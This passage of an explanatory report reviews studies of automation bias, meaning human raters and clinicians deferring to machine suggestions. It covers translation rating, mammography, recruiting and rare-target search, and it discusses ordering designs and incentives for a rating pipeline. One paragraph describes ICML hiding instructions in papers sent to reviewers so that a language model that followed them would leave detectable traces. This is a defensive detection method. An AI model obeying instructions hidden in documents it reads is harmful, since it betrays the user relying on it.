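The second argument for low bias was that raters made about as many changes to the machine's marks at the end of the task as at the beginning. This is evidence that they did not become more likely to accept the marks over time. They could still have relied on them too much from the start, as Zouhar and colleagues recognised when they turned to the planted nonsense.

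A steady acceptance rate is weak evidence that raters remain critical of a machine's suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked students to label tweets about pandemic measures. One group accepted 73% of the machine's suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, which the researchers took as a sign that the students remained critical. On the tweets used to check quality, these students were 91% accurate, against 71% for students without suggestions. But the machine's training data included the expert labels for those same tweets, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of them, so the check contained almost no wrong suggestions for the students to reject. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the machine was right only 68% of the time.

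Translators seemed to trust the machine less after they saw it fail. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after. The crowdworkers did not react this way to three early errors. They may not have noticed them, perhaps because those errors were less obvious than nonsense in the middle of a sentence.

The machine marked no errors in about 24% of the segments, and raters added none to 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the machine finds most errors, and propose saving money by skipping such segments. But raters who trusted the machine would produce the same result, so only blind ratings of those segments can show which explanation is right.

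Assistance raised the number of errors raters marked per segment from 0.45 to 1.63, close to the machine's 1.51. Many of the extra marks may be real errors rather than copied false alarms, because blind raters miss a great deal. Kocmi and colleagues found that a second blind group marked 1.00 errors per segment, and that experts in the official WMT evaluation had marked 3.37. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a more thorough procedure found 90% of the errors marked by WMT's blind raters, who had marked only 21% of the errors it found.

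Machines are also still poor at locating errors exactly. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites WMT25 results in which the best automated raters scored 9–13% on a measure of how precisely and completely they marked faulty characters, while people scored 47%. A human rater who assumes that unmarked text is correct can therefore miss many errors.

Assisted raters also agreed with one another more. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two sets of ratings put the translations in the same order:

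| | Blind | With machine's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, scores they gave | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Two raters, scores calculated from marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Same rater months apart, scores they gave | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Same rater months apart, scores calculated from marks | 0.282 | 0.689 |

Zouhar and colleagues attribute the higher agreement on marks to the shared starting point. They argue that automation bias cannot explain the consistency of the scores, because people alone assigned them. But every rater saw the same marks before scoring, which could push all the scores in one direction. The mean score was 76.7 with marks and 81.8 without them. The assisted scores of individual segments tracked the separate WMT expert ratings more closely than the blind scores did, which is better evidence of quality than their consistency.

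The ranking of translation systems is the strongest reason for concern. Assisted raters and the machine, which was built on GPT-4, both put a GPT-4 translation system first, whereas the WMT experts had put the human translation first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems built on the same model and suggest using two different models to mark errors. They also warn against using assisted ratings to evaluate automated raters. Their experiment makes it unlikely that translators stopped reading the text, but it does not show that bias was low for subtle errors or false marks, which the researchers did not plant.

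### Radiologists at different levels of experience

Medical experiments have produced much larger effects. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

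| Radiologists' experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists only when the machine's suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced ones gave the wrong grade more often than the right one. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that exaggerated how suspicious an image looked.

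Because the results include no unaided readings, the table can't show how much the suggestions reduced accuracy. Some of the 12 images may have been harder than others. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than those in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that even experts accept wrong suggestions, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so in a clinic.

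Two smaller studies did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so it is uncertain whether the most experienced readers were really unaffected.

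Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found that when experienced readers used AI, they missed more of the cancers that it had missed. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases alone and again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze settled on points in those images slightly less often, falling from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second.

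False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 cases without cancer that the AI wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% when they saw the AI's prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy patient whose scan six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI's false prompts on the screen. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false prompts, perhaps because a prompt points to a place they can inspect.

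Another explanation is that readers became more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round. They would then have caught fewer cancers and cleared more healthy cases, whatever the AI had marked. Every reader used the AI in that round, so the study cannot separate its influence from such a change. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would have helped to separate the two.

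Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. All of them had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether the training reduced the harm.

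### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

When raters cannot judge an item, the retailer could let them choose "cannot tell" and pass the item to someone who knows the refund rules. A displayed rating may discourage them from choosing this option, because it gives them a rating to accept when they have none of their own.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested a similar choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI in their study almost always got wrong.

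In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last experiment was the most similar to showing raters an automated rating, because the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it. Without money at stake, they declined 35% of the questions when no advice appeared and 1% when it did. Their share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%. Because the group with advice answered more questions but got fewer right, the wrong advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading participants to answer questions they would otherwise have declined.

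Wrong advice also made people more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, participants working alone averaged 29.6 out of 100 and those who could consult the AI averaged 75.9. A retailer that asks for a second opinion only when raters feel unsure would therefore miss many of the answers that need one.

Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. When the AI's advice appeared automatically, these incentives raised the share of questions participants declined from 1% to 7% and the share they answered correctly from 7% to 14%. Participants who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often when they had these incentives. The crowdworkers' bonus had no such effect, perhaps because it rewarded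 only the top 10% and carried no penalty for wrong answers.

The experiments do not show what happens when the advice is usually right. In that case, it would often be sensible for raters to answer instead of declining. A rater who is unsure about the refund period may be wise to accept the label from a machine that is right nine times out of ten, but the retailer would no longer learn that the rater was unsure.

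### When a display raises accuracy but hides errors

Showing raters the machine's label can make them less accurate on its mistakes but more accurate overall. Suppose the retailer's raters label 75% of answers correctly without seeing the machine's label, whether or not the machine is right. When they see its label, they are correct on 90% of the answers it gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong. In the terms used above, their overcorrection rate is 10% and their undercorrection rate is 55%.

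If the machine is right on a share p of the answers, showing its labels raises average accuracy when

90p + 45(1 − p) > 75,

which means that p must be above two thirds. The display adds 15 percentage points where the machine is right and removes 30 where it is wrong, so right labels must outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. For 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| Machine is right on | Correct labels, blind rater | Correct labels, rater who sees the machine's | Machine errors caught, blind rater | Machine errors caught, rater who sees its labels |
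|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 750 | 720 | 300 of 400 | 180 of 400 |
| 80% | 750 | 810 | 150 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| 90% | 750 | 855 | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

When the machine is right 80% of the time, the display gives the retailer 60 more correct labels, but the rater misses 110 of the machine's errors instead of 50.

On the same figures, the retailer would do better to use the machine's labels unchanged once the machine's accuracy, p, exceeds 45/55, or about 82%. Above that level, raters who see the machine's labels spoil more right ones than they correct wrong ones. At 90%, the machine alone would produce 900 correct labels, 45 more than the assisted rater. In this example, an assisted rater is more accurate than both the machine and an unassisted rater only when the machine is right between about 67% and 82% of the time.

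These thresholds depend on raters' unaided accuracy, which is probably lower on the answers the machine gets wrong. If blind raters were correct on 80% of the answers the machine gets right and 55% of those it gets wrong, the display would add 10 points to the first figure and subtract 10 from the second, so the break-even point would fall to 50%. The retailer needs blind and assisted ratings of the same kinds of answers, along with reliable reference labels, to find its own break-even point.

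The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. But a rater's mistake could do, say, five times as much harm where the machine is also wrong, because nobody else will catch the error before it reaches a customer. With the original figures, the display would then be worthwhile only if 15p > 5 × 30(1 − p), so the machine would have to be right more than about 91% of the time.

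## Why raters may work less when a machine has already rated

The break-even calculation above assumed that raters catch the same share of the machine's mistakes however often it makes them. That is unlikely if checking takes effort. A rater who has found nothing wrong with the last fifty labels has little reason to look up the refund policy for the next one.

### When a check is worth the trouble

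For the rater, checking a label is worthwhile if

chance that the machine is wrong × chance of catching the mistake × reward for catching it > cost of checking.

Suppose that looking up the refund policy takes 12 seconds, which is worth 5 cents to someone earning $15 an hour. A rater who looks it up catches 80% of the machine's mistakes and never changes a correct label to a wrong one, and the retailer pays the rater $1 for each mistake caught. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, a check earns 0.20 × 0.80 × $1 = 16 cents on average, about three times its cost. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, a check earns only 1.6 cents, and the rater does better to accept the label without looking up the policy. Checking breaks even when the machine is wrong 6.25% of the time (5/80).

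| Machine is wrong on | Average earnings from a check | Rater checks? | Errors left in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 cents | Yes | 40 |
| 7% | 5.6 cents | Yes | 14 |
| 5% | 4 cents | No | 50 |
| 2% | 1.6 cents | No | 20 |

When a machine that is wrong on 7% of answers is replaced with one that is wrong on 5%, the number of errors that get through more than triples. That number is even higher than with a machine that is wrong on 20%.

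The rater's choice may be reasonable and still bad for the retailer. If each missed error costs the retailer $10, a check at a 2% error rate is worth 16 cents to the retailer but only 1.6 cents to the rater. The retailer would have to pay more than $3.12 per catch to make checking worthwhile for the rater. Many raters also check because they take pride in the work or fear losing it.

How much a rater checks depends on the error rate they believe the machine has. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes checked its advice more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar model of effort on language models that reviewed another model's drafts. The reviewers made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of cases, and switched between the two at an error rate between 2% and 5%. Reviewers told that 3% of drafts were faulty,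 when the true figure was 30%, made about seven fewer lookups per draft. As the paper acknowledges, these results are not direct evidence about people, who may cut back gradually instead of stopping altogether.

How much effort checking takes also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged an AI's answers with the help of various tools. When they had a language model's explanation, they relied more on the AI for answers that were hard to verify. This may be a sign that they were avoiding effort, according to the paper.

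### Recruiters with better and worse machines

The best-known test of whether a better machine makes people less careful is a field experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which predates today's language models. The paper uses a version of the calculation above in which a check always reveals the right answer. In that version, a more accurate machine leaves the person in doubt less often, so the person checks less often, and the final decisions can get worse.

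Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a post that needed mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. One group worked without recommendations. The others saw recommendations from a machine that was right more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and were told which. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and only the other 32 counted towards the results. The figures below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

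| | No machine | 75% machine | 85% machine | Near-perfect machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Made the right decision | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

(Apart from the results without a machine, these are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters and applications.)

Recruiters with the 75% machine spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than everyone else. This is the clearest result, and it fits the effort account. But recruiters with the 85% machine spent about as long as those with no machine, with no clear difference in the number of sections they opened. The weaker machine seems to have made people work more, but there is little sign that the better one made them work less than they would have alone. The extra 10 seconds may also have gone into puzzling over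 doubtful recommendations.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker machine scored higher on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident they were, but the difference was borderline significant (p-values of 0.05 and 0.06).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it might be better for the human to be asleep at the wheel. In this experiment it would have been, since a recruiter who copied every recommendation from the 85% machine would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters who used their own judgement were right roughly 10 points less often because they rejected too much good advice. Collins also quotes the claim in Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those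 with none, but Dell'Acqua estimated that they made slightly better ones.

### Inspecting after a robot or a colleague

A person who works after someone else may also put in less effort because the result no longer depends on them alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what and when the other person does the job well.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people put in less effort when they share a task with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on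 average, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

The images were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long. They expected the students with the robot to search less, but found no clear difference in time or in the area searched. Both groups said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot kept searching as before but paid less attention to what they saw. The result needs confirming in a larger study, because it concerns only five defects and the test statistic (Z = −1.83) would not be significant in a conventional two-sided test.

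A follow-up with human partners gave this explanation less support. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. In one experiment, pairs inspected the same images without seeing each other's marks, and neither person made less effort than people working alone. In another, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. These were accurate until the last 80 images, which contained nine Es but no marks.

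Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 8.9 for first inspectors. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically clear. Second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine unmarked letters and people working alone found 3.2, so the earlier marks did little or no harm. The pairs found a combined 6.1. A second check can therefore be worth having even if the second inspector tries less hard.

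Cymek also reviews two earlier experiments with larger effects. In a simulated chemical plant, second inspectors who were also doing two other tasks checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not when they could not see them. In a study of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a reliable first reader, but not after an unreliable one. Both results fit the effort calculation, since a reliable partner leaves less to find. People may cut back mainly when they are busy, which would explain the contrast with the letter search.

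### When mistakes become rare

A better machine also makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch, even for a rater who keeps checking, because people often miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the experiment that established this, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

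Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, so that about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference. Still, one would expect them to take more care over apparently real patients, and so to miss fewer cancers in the hospital.

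*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), based on an experiment with 60 people, instead attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention.

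For the retailer, this means the chance of catching a mistake can fall along with the machine's error rate. If that chance drops from 80% to 60% when the machine is wrong 2% of the time, a check earns 1.2 cents instead of 1.6. More importantly, even if raters were paid enough to check every label, 8 errors would remain in 1,000 answers instead of 4. These figures are illustrative. Nearly all the research concerns images, and a rater who compares a chatbot's answer with a written policy may be less prone to such misses.

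Simple remedies have tended not to work. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection but also raised false alarms. Airports use a similar method, projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The retailer could plant wrong labels on another 5% of answers and pay raters for catching those too. About 7% of the labels raters see would then be wrong, which in the example above is just enough to make checking worthwhile.

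### Raters who consult a model of their own

Hiding the machine's score doesn't guarantee a blind rating, because the rater can paste the answer into a chatbot and ask for a score. This takes a few seconds and may be easier than reading the refund policy. The retailer then believes it has an independent human rating when it has a second automated one, possibly from the same model that produced the hidden score.

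A widely cited 2023 estimate was that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarisation task. More recent figures vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded copying, pasting and typing. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. Each figure comes from about 50 people, and many of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests coordinated accounts. When they asked another 50 Prolific users not to use AI, they detected no use.

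Estimates from other samples differ. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of language-model use in up to 45% of one laboratory's submissions. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* cites an April 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool.

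Occasional use of language models seems to be common. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used them for some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. That is compatible with 8% of people using them in any single survey.

Expert raters also use language models to do their work, even after agreeing not to. In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. A language model that read the file and followed them would leave traces in the review. According to *AI's latest casualty*, 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had done so, 51 of them in more than half of their reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* acknowledges that this check is easy to evade, so the true number is probably higher.

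AI detection is least reliable where AI use is rare. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* (2026) gives one of its tools a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, meaning that nearly all the responses it flagged in testing were AI-written. But if a model wrote only ten of 1,000 responses and the tool caught all ten, it would also flag about six human ones, and its precision would fall to about 63%. A study that flags fewer than 1% of responses with a tool like this may be counting mostly false alarms.

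Researchers often have to rely on judgement instead. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed language-model use, mostly from the writing style or unusually fast completion.

Nearly all these methods need text, and a rater who only clicks on a 4 writes none. A rater who photographs the screen and asks a chatbot on a phone also leaves no record of copying. The retailer therefore cannot use the published rates to work out how many of its scores come from chatbots. Asking raters for a short written reason with some ratings would give the retailer text to inspect, although a model can write the reason too.

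### Why time is a poor guide

Fast completion is also a doubtful sign of language-model use. The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using one took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others. The difference was not statistically clear, but it gives no reason to think that the suspected users were faster. 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.

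Raters who are openly given machine help may not save time either, even when they defer to the machine. Crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) were no faster with suggested labels, and neither the recruiters with the 85% accurate machine nor the students with the robot clearly sped up.

A rater who works fast isn't necessarily careless. The students who inspected circuit boards alone went from 19 seconds per image to about 11 as they learned the task, and still found most of the defects. Rating time is most useful as evidence when it is extremely short, since nobody can read a long answer and consult a policy in three seconds. A log of whether the rater opened the policy is somewhat better evidence, but the circuit-board experiment recorded nearly the same kind of information, and it didn't show why one group missed more defects.

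### Pay and accountability

Raters paid per item lose money on every check, because they could spend those 12 seconds on the next item. Hourly pay removes that loss, unless the retailer also sets a target for items per hour. None of the experiments above compared the two kinds of pay, so the advantage of hourly pay for assisted rating is still a plausible guess.

Bonuses have had mixed results. They made no difference to the crowdworkers who checked emissions tables, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. All of Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy on top of an average hourly rate of about $40, so the experiment can't show what effect the bonus had. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial of how pay and bonuses affect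 covert use of language models. It is due to run until the end of December 2026.

A bonus for overall accuracy gives raters little reason to check a machine that is usually right. If the machine is right 98% of the time, checking every label and catching 80% of the errors raises a rater's score only from 98% to 99.6%. Paying raters for the errors they catch gives them a stronger incentive, but the retailer must also deduct something when they reject a correct label, or they will reject correct labels in the hope of a reward.

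Accountability may help if someone will see each rater's own work. In Cymek's letter search, people who knew that a partner would receive their marks spent longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect depends largely on how raters are judged. Suppose the retailer drops raters who often disagree with their colleagues, and all of them can see the machine's score. A rater who catches an error that the others accepted then looks unreliable and risks being dropped, so checking would not be worthwhile even if it took no effort.

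## Machine first, human first, or separately

A rater can see the machine's score before answering, after answering or not at all. The retailer chooses one of these options when it sets up its rating software, and the choice determines which ratings it can later treat as independent.

### Four possible orders

In the earlier example, a chatbot's polite answer gave the wrong refund period. A careful rater would score it 2, but the machine scored it 4.

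In machine-first rating, the rater sees the machine's score of 4 when the answer opens, then reads the answer and submits a single score. If that score is a 3, the retailer cannot tell whether the rater thought the answer deserved a 3, or thought it deserved a 2 and moved up toward the machine's score.

In a second look, the rater submits a 2, then sees the machine's 4 and either keeps the 2 or changes it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calls this sequential advice. If the software locks the first score, that score is blind to the machine's score for the same answer. It may not be fully independent, because by the 500th answer the rater has seen 499 of the machine's scores and may have started to score the way it does. A rater who knows the machine's score is coming may also take less care over the first one.

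In separate rating, the rater and the machine each score the answer without access to the other's score. A rule then combines the scores, or another person settles disagreements.

The retailer can also include the rater's score, say a 2, in the prompt that asks the machine for its own score. A retailer might do this deliberately, to have the machine review its raters' work, or by accident, if the software stores earlier ratings with each answer and sends the machine the whole record.

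| Order | What the retailer records | Who can influence whom | Human work for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | One human score, given with the machine's in view | Machine influences rater | 1,000 ratings |
| Second look | A blind human score and a final one | Machine influences the final score | 1,000 ratings and up to 1,000 second looks |
| Separate rating | A blind human score and a blind machine score | Neither influences the other | 1,000 ratings, plus one for each disagreement that a person settles |
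| Machine reads the human score | A blind human score and an influenced machine score | Rater influences machine | 1,000 ratings |

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared machine-first and human-first rating among professionals doing familiar work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible signs of disease. Eleven saw an AI system's predictions from the start. The other eight judged all 33 signs in an image before seeing the predictions, and could then revise their answers. The AI gave a confidence level for each sign, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or above.

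| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Jump in the probability of marking a finding at the flagging threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on low-disagreement findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on low-disagreement findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
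| Agreement among radiologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The first row is weak evidence of influence, because only about 7% of the findings were present, so anyone who marked most findings as absent would usually match the AI. On the flagged findings, which are more informative, the radiologists who saw the AI's predictions from the start followed them more often.

The jump at the threshold is the difference in radiologists' answers between findings that just missed a flag and findings that just received one. These findings should be much alike apart from the red triangle, so a sudden rise suggests that the triangle swayed people. However, the radiologists who answered first also showed a jump of 0.11, although they gave nearly all their answers before any triangle appeared. Something else, such as the particular findings near the threshold, probably explains part of the jump in both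 groups. The difference of 0.13 between the groups is therefore a safer estimate of the extra influence of showing the flags early.

That influence was mainly on non-critical findings. Radiologists marked 76% of flagged non-critical findings when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they answered first. For critical findings, which needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings.

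Early predictions seem to have helped slightly when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, but the evidence for harm is weak. The standard errors on the 62% and 66% are 2 and 4 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the gap. The difference in flagged findings (71% against 65%) is borderline, with a one-sided p-value of 0.07. With only 11 radiologists in one group and 8 in the other, a few unusual ones could change the results.

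The AI's true error rate is also uncertain. The researchers treated a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 other radiologists had marked it, and they deliberately chose images on which those radiologists disagreed. A participant who sided with the AI against the majority may therefore sometimes have been right. For this reason, the researchers reported separate results for findings on which they expected little disagreement.

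Answering first did not noticeably slow people down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though times varied so much from person to person that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Holding to a first answer

The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI, even though it was more accurate overall. Having people answer first can therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

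Forty-seven of the 70 changes added a finding that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had not marked. Because the AI flagged about 11% of all findings, those additions raised the share of flagged findings that the group marked from about 61% to 65%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the same predictions raised that share by about 10 percentage points when radiologists saw them before answering and 4 when they saw them afterward. The radiologists who answered first also reported that the AI had helped with fewer images, 17% compared with 36% in the other group.

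People may hold to a first answer for several reasons. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, suggests that answering first gives people something to compare with the machine's answer, but may also commit them to their own. Fogliato and colleagues point to the effort of reopening a task that people consider finished. Their software may also have contributed, since a radiologist who did nothing kept all 33 answers.

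People revised their answers far more often in an experiment that made them answer again. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one condition, participants answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They then had to enter a second answer, and they switched in 44% of these cases.

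They were also fairly good at choosing when to switch. Judging by the published percentages, they adopted the AI's answer in about 59% of disagreements when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the radiologists, but the result suggests that the retailer should ask raters for a new decision on each disagreement instead of just allowing them to revise.

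In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets from earlier experiments and found results between these extremes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

A pipeline's rules can also favour the first answer. In *WhoSaidIt*, the language-learning company Duolingo had one trained annotator per language relabel short texts for what they revealed about the speaker, such as age or diet. A senior expert saw the model's output only afterwards, reviewed selected disagreements and checked a random sample. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This protects the labels from a persuasive but wrong model, but also keeps some human mistakes.

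Those mistakes may have been common in the original labels. For eight of the nine attributes, more than 90% of the positive labels people had assigned in routine work were right, but people had often missed about half of the texts that deserved one. The true miss rate was probably lower, because the sample contained about twice as many disagreements with a model as agreements, and the guidelines had changed since the original labelling. No group saw the model's output first, so the project shows that the protocol is practical but not that it produces better labels.

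### Whether answering first improves accuracy

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of whether people rely less on a machine if they have to think first. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it.

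| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Three designs that encouraged thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Taken together, the three designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions, but they made no difference to overall accuracy. The designs did not differ clearly from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. Participants also found these designs more complex than an immediate suggestion.

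Two later experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), also found that answering first helps against wrong advice. Participants judged defendants from witness statements with help from a fictitious AI. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy most when participants saw them before making their own judgement. In the first experiment, each of the 150 participants judged only three cases, and the AI was wrong only in the last, so that experiment could not show how people respond to repeated mistakes.

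Yan's experiment has more data on each person and tested both right and wrong advice. It randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups, one of which worked without AI. The other two received AI recommendations on 12 classroom problems, such as how to respond to a pupil who rarely speaks in class. Experts had judged half the recommendations sound, and the other half contained a plausible mistake. With misleading recommendations, teachers who answered before seeing them had 1.9 times the other AI group's odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason for it (95% interval 1.4 to 2.6). With sound recommendations, the odds ratio was 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13). This is compatible with no difference, but also with a sizeable loss from answering first, which would matter more in a pipeline whose machine is usually right.

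Experiments that report overall accuracy have often found that order makes little difference. Kokje and colleagues found no clear difference in any of three preregistered experiments between showing participants the AI's answer immediately, on request or only after they disagreed with it. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, AI advice helped people detect deepfakes equally well whether it came before or after their initial judgement. A 2021 experiment by Fogliato and two colleagues on predicting re-arrest also found similar results for the two orders.

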